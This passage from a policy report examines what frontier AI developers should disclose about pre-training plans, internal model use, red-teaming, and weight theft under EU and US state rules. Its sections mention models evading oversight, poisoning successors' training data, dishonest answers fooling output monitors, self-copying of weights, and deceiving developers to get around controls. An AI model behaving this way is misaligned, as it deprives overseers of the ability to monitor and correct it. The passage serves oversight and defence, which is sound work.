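Government testers could use the dates to plan their work, and security agencies could help protect the cluster from spies. Officials could also check the figures against one another, because computing, data and training time should be roughly in proportion. Together, the figures could help them estimate how capable the model will be. If a company forecast modest abilities from an enormous run, officials could ask about it early enough to act on the answer.

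The testing plan would also be useful afterwards, because a government holding it would notice if a company had promised outside testers eight weeks and then gave them five days. Forecasts can be wrong, so a developer would also need to say how it would notice an unexpected ability during the run and what would make it stop.

Belfield expects this to add little work, since a company already has the information before it begins such an expensive project. The commercial objection is more serious, because start and end dates hint at a release date that a competitor might hurry to beat. Belfield leaves open how to balance this risk against the public's interest in preparing. Telling only the government would still help testers and security agencies, but schools and job centres would lose the early warning. The cluster's location is harder to keep secret, because satellite images can show very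 large sites and their power supplies.

Executive Order 14110 required some reporting of this kind until Trump revoked it. Article 52 of the EU AI Act still requires a narrower form of early notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. The public transparency reports in the three states don't help at this stage.

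### Why an unreleased model can be dangerous

Unlike a customer's chatbot, which normally can't access the developer's training systems, a model working for the developer's own engineers may be able to edit the training code, generate data for the next model, run safety tests or access the weights. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) calls these "privileged tasks". The paper also covers models that are on sale, because releasing a model doesn't make its work inside the company any safer.

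If such a model had goals its developer didn't intend, or if an attacker had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison its successor's training data. The poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that a model producing training data in bulk could poison its successor with a tiny share of its output. People inside the company could also misuse a powerful model that nobody outside knew about, and thieves could steal it. The model also has no outside users to notice and report its faults.

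Developers use new models widely before release. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used extensively in the later stages of its development. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for misaligned behaviour before wide internal use, and staff reported an average fourfold rise in productivity. Anthropic published these details voluntarily, and they show how much the company relied on the model and how short the test was.

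ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a September letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for more examination of models before both internal use and public release. The groups were campaigning for a law, so their complaint is weak evidence of how often such events happen. But developers can't address it with a report due only at release.

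### The summaries that state laws require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

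New York will require confidential quarterly summaries as well. In Illinois, large developers will send theirs to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security every three months, unless they and the agency agree on another reasonable schedule. These duties apply even if a developer never releases a model, so state officials can learn about models used only internally.

The states will receive summaries of whatever the developers assessed. A developer might describe its strongest internal model, what the model can change and how people check its work, or it might write a page stating that it reviewed the risks and found them acceptable. The EU's Code is slightly more specific, since it requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the developer has used that model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues find that neither California's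 law nor the Code specifies which details about internal use developers should disclose.

### A fuller report on internal use

To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories, and they set out what companies might fear from each.

| Subject | What a developer would disclose | What it might fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; test scores on AI research tasks; internal models' share of computing; large gaps in ability | Competitors learn its plans or speed up their own research |
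| Use | Which tasks models do; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work people review | Competitors copy its workflows; the public sees how little people review |
| Safeguards | How it monitors models; how it tested the monitoring; scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid detection |
| Governance | Which uses it bans; who has access; which behaviours it watches for and how it would respond | Readers see weak internal processes |

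They would start with the four disclosures they think offer the most benefit for the least risk: the behaviours a developer watches for and how it plans to respond, the gaps in ability between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews.

A developer could answer the first three in general terms. The answer to the fourth is a percentage, which could mislead. A company might review 95% of changes but not those to the code that sets the model's rewards. A reviewer who approves 400 changes a day also isn't examining each one closely. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for the reviewing methods as well as the percentage, and a standard would need to require both.

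Test scores stay useful for less time. The proposal mentions RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure AI research and software skills, but acknowledges that the best models may be near the top of these tests. Once several models score close to the maximum, the scores no longer show which one improved sharply.

Charnock and colleagues prefer separate, regular reports to an extra section in the system card. A system card covers one released model, so a developer could leave out internal research that had nothing to do with that release. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If little had changed, the developer could save work by mostly confirming its last report. They didn't study how much staff and time the reports would require, but they expect setting up the first one to take the most.

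### Measuring how much AI builds AI

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. Some observers expect these systems to take over that research completely. The companies hold most of the facts needed to judge whether those observers are right.

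On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published some figures on its use of Claude in AI research and development. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that a person set a broad goal, Claude did most of the work from start to finish, and people supervised, checked and made the final decisions. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

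Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were running on its internal platform at any one time. Automated monitoring blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly 20,000. A separate check flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers after filtering. These figures let outsiders ask what the filters removed and how often they were wrong. Anthropic also reported that safety research used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

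Anthropic acknowledged that the line between work Claude led and work it shared was partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside checks. A developer that drew the line differently could report 10% or 40% for the same work.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on an ARI framework intended to give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in building new models. ARI's detailed August scheme, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file quarterly reports on the automation of their research and report a material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI modeled these requirements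 on the reports that US companies file for investors.

The main measure would be the share of computing that goes to autonomous AI work, which an auditor can check against server records. Developers could supplement it with their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work that AI replaced, but these are much harder to check. The share of computing could still jump without any real change in who does the research, because one large experiment uses a great deal of computing, while an agent that repairs a broken data pipeline overnight may use very little.

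ARI would also have developers report how many AI outputs people examine and whether that oversight is meaningful. Its criteria include whether people can intervene before an output enters the wider research process, whether the volume and speed of outputs leave time for a real check, and whether supervisors have enough information to judge safety. These criteria would help identify poor oversight that a percentage alone could miss, such as a reviewer approving 400 changes a day.

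The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish combined findings each year. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful report alone. ARI gives three reasons for focusing on this subject: faster research can increase every other risk, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and governments need evidence about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. Anthropic's figures support frequent reporting, because Claude's share rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August, and an annual report filed in February would have missed the increase.

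### Is method too valuable to disclose?

Companies compete on training methods, so they have good reason to keep parts of them secret. A developer may spend heavily on failed experiments before it finds a good mix of training stages and rewards. If it disclosed that mix, competitors could copy it without paying for the experiments. In *AI Model Facts*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says disclosure should inform users without stifling innovation or weakening American competitiveness. The firm invests in AI companies and has an interest in light rules, but its concern is reasonable.

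The case for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others. Exact training settings and reward code could help a competitor directly. The principles behind a model's behaviour reveal far less, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish theirs. Disclosing the order of magnitude of computing power used also reveals little when outside researchers publish estimates of it. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction for safety work, arguing that a general account of how a developer shapes a model's behaviour rarely exposes a weakness, but details of a particular monitor might.

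The commercial risk of disclosure also depends on who receives the information. A regulator won't use the exact computing figure to build a competing model, and EU law requires the authorities to keep such information confidential and secure. The remaining commercial risk is a leak, which is a reason to collect only the detail officials will use.

If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing to automated research, its competitors might do the same and give less time to safety, which would be worse than lost profits. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving the full ones to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Companies would still feel pressure to race, since they also learn about each other from staff and suppliers, but the disclosure would add less to it.

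Some information is embarrassing without being commercially valuable. If people review only a tenth of the changes that AI makes to a training pipeline, publishing that number could damage the developer's reputation and attract regulators' attention. But it wouldn't help a competitor train a better model, so the developer would have a weak case for calling the number a trade secret.

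## What should a red-teaming report contain?

A red-teaming report should list what the testers found and also let a reader judge how hard they tried to break the model and what they might have missed.

### How a red-team exercise runs

A red team first decides which adversary to imitate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible adversary, a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science training. The team then recruits testers suited to that threat, who might include virologists, who can tell a useful answer from one that only sounds right, and people who are good at getting around AI safeguards.

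The developer and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, how long they have and whom to call if they find something urgent. They also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack, preferably written before testing starts. The testers then probe the model, log each attempt and rank their findings by severity. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers try variations of their attacks, because a fix may stop one attack but not a similar one.

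Published accounts of AI red teaming usually describe only the attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Carnegie Mellon University, draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none described planning the exercise, scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. The teams may have done these things without reporting them, but readers can't tell. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt cybersecurity practices, including written rules of engagement. Others think AI is so different that these practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The dispute matters less for reporting, because either kind of team could state which attacker it imitated and for how long.

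A capability evaluation, by contrast, gives every model the same questions or tasks and usually produces a score. Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, covers capability evaluations but not red teaming. Readers need both kinds of result. If a model has little knowledge of viruses, it matters less that testers got past its safeguards. And if a developer tests weapons knowledge with the safeguards on, a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer.

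### What "we red-teamed the model" leaves out

Meta reported red teaming and expert-designed tests for weapons risks without giving details, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examine a typical claim of this sort, that an outside red team found no added weapons risk above a threshold. To evaluate this claim, a reader would need the testing protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the tests. They find that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

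Suppose one company hires four generalists for two days and gives them a chat window on an early version of its model. A second company hires eight virologists and security researchers for 20 days, lets them read the model's reasoning, and gives them the version it will sell. If neither team finds anything serious, both companies can truthfully write that outside experts red-teamed their model and found no serious weakness.

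The first company may also have kept training its model after the tests, so the testers never saw the version customers use. The scoring rule can change the result too, since one team might count any answer that touches on a forbidden subject while another counts only answers that an expert thinks would work.

Even a thorough exercise can miss a rare failure. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and one person makes 100 independent attempts, which could take an afternoon. The chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

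Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts and every one fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out rates above about 1%, but not a rate just below that. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000 attempts. A developer could truthfully report no successes in 300 attempts on a model that an attacker has a better-than-even chance of breaking within 100.

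Real attempts are rarely independent. If three hundred versions of one idea all fail for the same reason, the testers have learned much less than the formula implies. A skilled attacker also learns from failures, so the hundredth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. A report should therefore give the number of distinct approaches as well as the number of attempts.

### Can readers compare attack success rates?

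Developers and researchers often reduce red teaming to an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got past the safeguards. This rate can change with the number of tries per request, even when the model and the attack stay the same. Suppose one laboratory tries each harmful request once and succeeds with 3% of them. Another tries each request ten times and counts it as a success if any try works. If every try is independent and has a 3% chance of success, the second laboratory will report a rate of 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

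Chouldechova and others argued in 2025 that many published comparisons have problems like this. Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise that work as showing that the choice of measurement often explained the reported differences better than attack quality did. They also cite experiments by Panfilov and others in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automated output monitor the researchers tried. If an answer looks harmful but is wrong, an automated scorer may record a successful attack even though the attacker has gained nothing.

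A success rate is still a good way to compare one model before and after a fix, as long as the testers keep everything else the same. For comparisons between companies, it seems safer to require raw counts and the scoring rule behind them, so that readers can see which figures are comparable. If a standard instead prescribed the same requests, number of tries and scoring rule for everyone, developers could train their models to resist those requests, and the scores would improve faster than the safeguards.

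### STREAM, item by item

STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist of 28 items for system cards. Its first version covers benchmarks, or fixed tests, of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, warn that it isn't sufficient for reporting red teaming, but they expect many of the items to apply to it too.

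They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had developed for analysing reports of weapons-risk tests. The three lead authors each extended it separately to cover gaps they had noticed in recent system cards, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies gave feedback. Five people then scored two system cards with a near-final version, and the team clarified its wording in response to their comments.

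The first three items connect a test to a threat. The developer explains which ability the test measures and what kind of attacker and weapon it concerns. The developer also states whether any score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, which scores would be, and whether it chose those scores before testing. Finally, it gives at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out, and says whether the sample is typical.

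Nine items cover how the test works and who marks it. The developer gives the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. It describes the format and scoring, including any departure from the method the test's designers recommend, and reports who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people marked the answers, it reports their qualifications, how they were recruited, what instructions they followed, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed with each other. If an AI model marked the answers, the developer names the model, describes its instructions and any modifications to it, and reports whether anyone checked its marks against an expert's.

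Three more items concern elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. The developer identifies the version tested and how it differs from the one on sale. It lists the safeguards that were on and how hard the testers tried to get past them. It also describes the prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training the testers used. These items matter a great deal in red teaming because a half-hearted attempt can make an unsafe model look safe.

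The developer should report the most relevant scores, usually the average and the highest, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. It should also report the margin of error, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards.

A score of 60% means little without a comparison, so five items cover how to interpret the score. If people also took the test, the developer reports who they were, how it recruited them, how they scored, whether their version differed from the model's, and what time, resources and incentives they had. If no people took it, the developer explains why and offers another way to interpret the score.

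The last five items are about judgement. The developer should report what it concluded about the risk and from which evidence. It should say what result would have changed its mind, and whether it recorded that in advance. It should estimate how much better the model might perform in the next three to six months, as people find better ways to use it. It should also disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which would reveal a rushed review, and whether anyone disagreed.

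A developer gets one point for satisfying an item, half a point for meeting its stated minimum, and no points otherwise. The points measure only the quality of the reporting. A badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it completely, but outsiders could then see what was wrong with it. Reporting seems to take little work, since McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many items took only a few sentences.

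### What to add for red teaming

Red-team results depend more on the testers' ingenuity than benchmark scores do, so a report needs more about the people and their attempts. An adequate one might include entries like these invented ones:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | A small group with undergraduate training in biology wants help making a dangerous virus |
| Testers | Three virologists and three specialists in attacking AI systems; four of the six from outside the company |
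| Time | 20 business days; 960 hours in total |
| Access | The finished product, the model's written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards |
| Version | Same as the release version, except for one safeguard that the developer added a week later |
| Attempts | 900 on the finished product, using 14 distinct approaches |
| Scoring rule | Two virologists must agree that the answer helps more than a web search would |
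| Findings | Nine successes, from two of the approaches; one approach gave seriously harmful help |
| Fixes | The serious approach failed in 200 new attempts; the other still works occasionally, and the developer monitors for it |
| Gaps | Nobody tested languages other than English |

A reader could learn a lot from this without learning how to repeat an attack. By the 3/n rule, the 200 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5%, so the fix may be incomplete. A regulator could ask for more attempts, or ask why the testers used only English. Staff at a company building on the model would know that one weakness remains and could add their own monitoring.

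### How three system cards compare with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. The cards were among the most detailed of their time, but they came out before STREAM, so they show where practice started and may not reflect how companies report now. The scorers had also helped write STREAM, which they partly made up for by having two people score most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. They didn't score red teaming because STREAM doesn't cover it.

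| System card | Items at least partly met, for its best-reported test | One strength | One gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 | Explained clearly how it had changed a test of laboratory protocols | Didn't explain the effect of using an easier version of a virology test |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | Gave human scores for the virology test | Gave no sample from a private 33-question bioweapons test |
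| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Gave labelled margins of error for the virology test | Gave no human scores |

The o3 card shows why such gaps matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably hit its ceiling, so readers of the card had no way to see that o3 was better at virology than o1.

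Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the others. The model had an advantage on the virology test because the experts had taken the harder version, but readers can still learn far more about the risk from this comparison than from one with an older Gemini.

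Of the 23 items that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three cards. None of the cards gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Companies could close many of the other gaps by copying each other.

Later documents disclose a little more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic described how it varied the computing power available in some cyberattack and weapons tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and another outside group published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat this as the most cooperative kind of disclosure now available, but note that Anthropic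 redacted key sections of its risk report and relied largely on internal methods to test capabilities, so outsiders can't reproduce the results that matter for safety.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

European regulators are entitled to much of what these public cards leave out. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The Code treats red teaming as a form of model evaluation, so its evaluation rules apply to red teaming.

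In the Model Report, the developer explains why it judged the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it used, and states the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer gives all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explains the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with people. It must estimate the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model pushed to its full ability. It also describes each safeguard and its limitations, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

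The AI Office also gets at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Random selection matters because a developer could otherwise show only polite refusals. The right to ask for more is important because an official with five samples has only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of seeing a failure that happens 1% of the time.

A developer may redact the Model Report only if national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must first submit an interim report with the reasons for release. The developer must update the report when something undermines those reasons, and normally every six months for its most capable models. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

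Outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, must normally test the model. The outside evaluators need experience with the particular risk, and they can't depend on the developer financially or take direction from its managers. A developer can go without them if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

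Both internal and outside evaluators should get enough access, information, time, computing power and engineering help. Access can include the model's reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards, as far as security allows. The Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. Kodama and Chen call this a recommendation, so a company could allow five days and argue that this was enough. But the company would have to describe in its Model Report the access and resources it provided, or have the evaluators describe them directly to the AI Office.

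The developer includes any report by an outside evaluator where confidentiality allows, and the evaluator keeps control over its publication. The Code doesn't specifically require the number of attempts or distinct approaches in a red-team exercise. A careful AI Office could still ask for both as details of how the evaluation was done.

The public receives much less. Developers publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so a developer could leave out how long testing lasted.

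### How little a state summary can contain

State transparency reports are public, whereas comparable EU disclosures go to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. But the state reports need to contain much less about testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to summarise their risk assessments, outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their frameworks, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

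A company might write: "We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework. The risks were acceptable. One outside organisation took part in testing biological risks." This covers most of what the law requires, but a reader couldn't tell whether the outside organisation had the model for a month or an afternoon. The law doesn't set a minimum number of testers or hours, or require the company to say which version of the model the testers used.

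New York's RAISE Act calls for similar summaries, which a developer can include in a system card. The developer must justify any redactions and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which might let the department ask for more by defining what an adequate summary contains.

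California's legislature reduced these duties late in the process. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that simplified the disclosures, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The last change protects a company that honestly misjudges a new model. It also makes overconfidence based on weak red teaming harder to punish, because the company may have believed its own results.

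Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to be vague. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer can be fined if it promises four weeks of outside testing and then allows only one. Promising only "appropriate" testing carries little risk. A standard that set the same minimum contents for everyone would remove the advantage of being vague.

### Protecting outside testers

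A company can discourage outside testers by suing them, closing their accounts or refusing them access to its next model. Even if it does none of these things, testers who fear retaliation may search less thoroughly or keep quiet about what they find.

The European Commission's Code addresses this for models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. They also can't train on the evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without permission. Without this rule, a developer could train the model to handle the evaluators' specific examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

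To qualify for the protection, testers must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, or threaten anyone with their findings. They must not deliberately access sensitive user data unlawfully, and if they come across any, they should collect only what they need and delete it as soon as they can. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days after learning of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

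These are reasonable conditions, but the developer decides who qualifies. It must publish its selection criteria, and the criteria may differ for the less protected version. It's unclear whether the same protection covers a critical researcher the developer turns down, or a hobbyist who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary account. Developers that haven't signed the Code haven't made the promise.

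In California, SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection to employees who assess or manage risk, as Kodama and Chen explain. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection. An outside red-teamer who discovers that a company has misdescribed the tests may therefore have to rely on other laws or on the contract, which the company probably drafted. A disclosure standard could require developers to publish the terms they impose on testers, including any right to delay or veto publication. Readers could then give less weight to a favourable report if the testers weren't free to publish criticism.

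### Reporting a weakness without teaching its use

In ordinary software, a tester tells the company about a flaw, the company fixes it with a small change to the code, and the details become public afterwards. This process often doesn't work for AI. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have known for over a decade that slightly altered images can fool image classifiers, but have made little progress on a general fix. And if a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. If disclosure had to wait for a complete fix, the details of some flaws might never be published.

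Sinha and colleagues suggest reporting such a flaw at two levels, as cybersecurity does. One entry describes the class of weakness, and separate entries record specific ways to exploit it. A developer can then disclose that the class exists and that a given product is vulnerable, while withholding the working examples. They also recommend longer delays before disclosure and coordination among more parties, since the same weakness may affect several companies' models.

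A public entry could give the kind of harm, its severity, the versions affected, the number of attempts and successes, what the developer did about it, and whether anyone outside the company has confirmed the fix. It would leave out the wording of the attack, the sequence of steps and any dangerous answer. Even this could encourage attackers by revealing that a weakness exists. So when a weakness is serious and the developer can still fix it, it makes sense for the developer to delay the entry briefly and give the details to a government institute in the meantime.

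To keep omissions from becoming a loophole, STREAM lets a developer withhold details from its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The statement would need to be specific. "We reviewed the redacted material" is much less useful than "we repeated the attack 50 times on the release version and it failed every time", and even that result is consistent with a success rate of about 6%.

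Vishwarupe and colleagues go further by tying what a developer can claim to the evidence it shares. They propose three levels of disclosure for research papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Evidence that is safe to publish can fully support a claim. If only confidential reviewers can see the evidence, the claim can still be strong, but the authors must explain their redactions and what the reviewers covered. If even reviewers can't see it, the authors may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Most system cards never go through a conference, so the proposal wouldn't cover them, but a disclosure standard could adopt the same rule. A developer that wouldn't show its red-team results to any outsider could then report having done the work but couldn't cite the results as evidence that the model was safe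 to release.

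## When should the theft of a model be reported, and what should the report say?

A developer can respond to red-team findings by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model, because it still controls the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of those limits, so a government may need to hear about a theft well before anyone is harmed. The EU's Code of Practice requires a report at that stage, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't.

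### What a thief can take

A model's weights are files that can be copied quickly. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Transferring it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes just under two hours. A thief who copied at a hundredth of that speed to hide the transfer among ordinary traffic would need about a week.

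A developer can't recall a stolen copy of its model, and most of the developer's safeguards won't work on it. Filters that screen questions and answers normally run on the developer's servers, so the stolen copy runs without them. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, but a thief can remove them with further training. The thief's main obstacle is computing power, since running a large model takes many specialised chips. A disgruntled employee might not have the chips, but could sell the files or post them online for someone who does.

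Stolen code and training secrets are less dangerous in the short run than a stolen model. Chip designs and training software can help a rival build its own model over months or years, but a thief can't use them directly to get instructions for making a virus.

Distillation copies a model without access to the developer's storage. A company opens accounts, sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, and the company needs its own computing power to make it. But the new model may gain much of the original's ability without its refusals, because the company chooses which answers to train on.

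The European Commission's Code describes the security threats a developer should expect. Its "insider threats" include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, a model that copies its own weights, and accidental leaks. The baseline outside attacker is a group roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, which starts with no access to the company and spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

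### Documented cases, and who announced them

In one of the best-documented thefts, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, but the charges didn't concern model weights. Ding was meanwhile in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

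The Justice Department announced Ding's arrest on 6 March 2024 (Fortune, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024), about 22 months after the first uploads. Google has said it cooperated with law enforcement (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the uploads went on for about eleven months, and a more careful thief might have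 done better.

Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in October, in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, that the US had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

In a different sort of insider case, prosecutors accuse a former engineer on OpenAI's product team of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and a court ordered the engineer to stay in custody, as Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported in October 2026. Such a device could pick up what executives say about protecting model weights, though it can't copy the weights themselves.

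The distillation disputes of 2026 involve much larger operations. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In October, Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, described a flaw the security firm Xint found in OpenAI's "compaction" process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move a model's reasoning traces, its written intermediate steps, from one model to another. A company that could collect those traces might distil a rival model more cheaply, because a worked solution teaches a model more than a bare answer. Xint's demonstration isn't evidence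 that a competitor had done this.

These accounts came from prosecutors, security agencies and outside researchers. No AI disclosure law required the companies to announce any of the events, and none is known to have involved the theft of frontier weights. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a US developer whose weights were stolen could usually have kept the theft secret.

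### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the text published by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines four kinds:

- somebody accesses, alters or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
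- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York and Illinois use almost the same definition. In all three states, a theft of weights is reportable under the first item only if it kills or injures someone, whereas a model's deception is reportable as soon as it shows increased risk. There seems to be little reason to treat theft differently, since weights in the hands of a criminal group also increase the risk of a catastrophe.

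No other part of the law obviously covers a theft that hasn't yet caused harm. All three states have a 24-hour deadline for cases with an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover a theft that threatens lives but hasn't yet injured anyone.

The second item doesn't help much either. California counts intangible property, so the loss of a very expensive set of weights could conceivably count as $1 billion in damage. But a catastrophic risk also has to arise from something the model does, such as helping with a weapon or evading control, and in this case the loss comes from an intruder copying the files. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, explains that New York also doesn't count a fall in the company's value as property damage.

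### How New York narrowed its law

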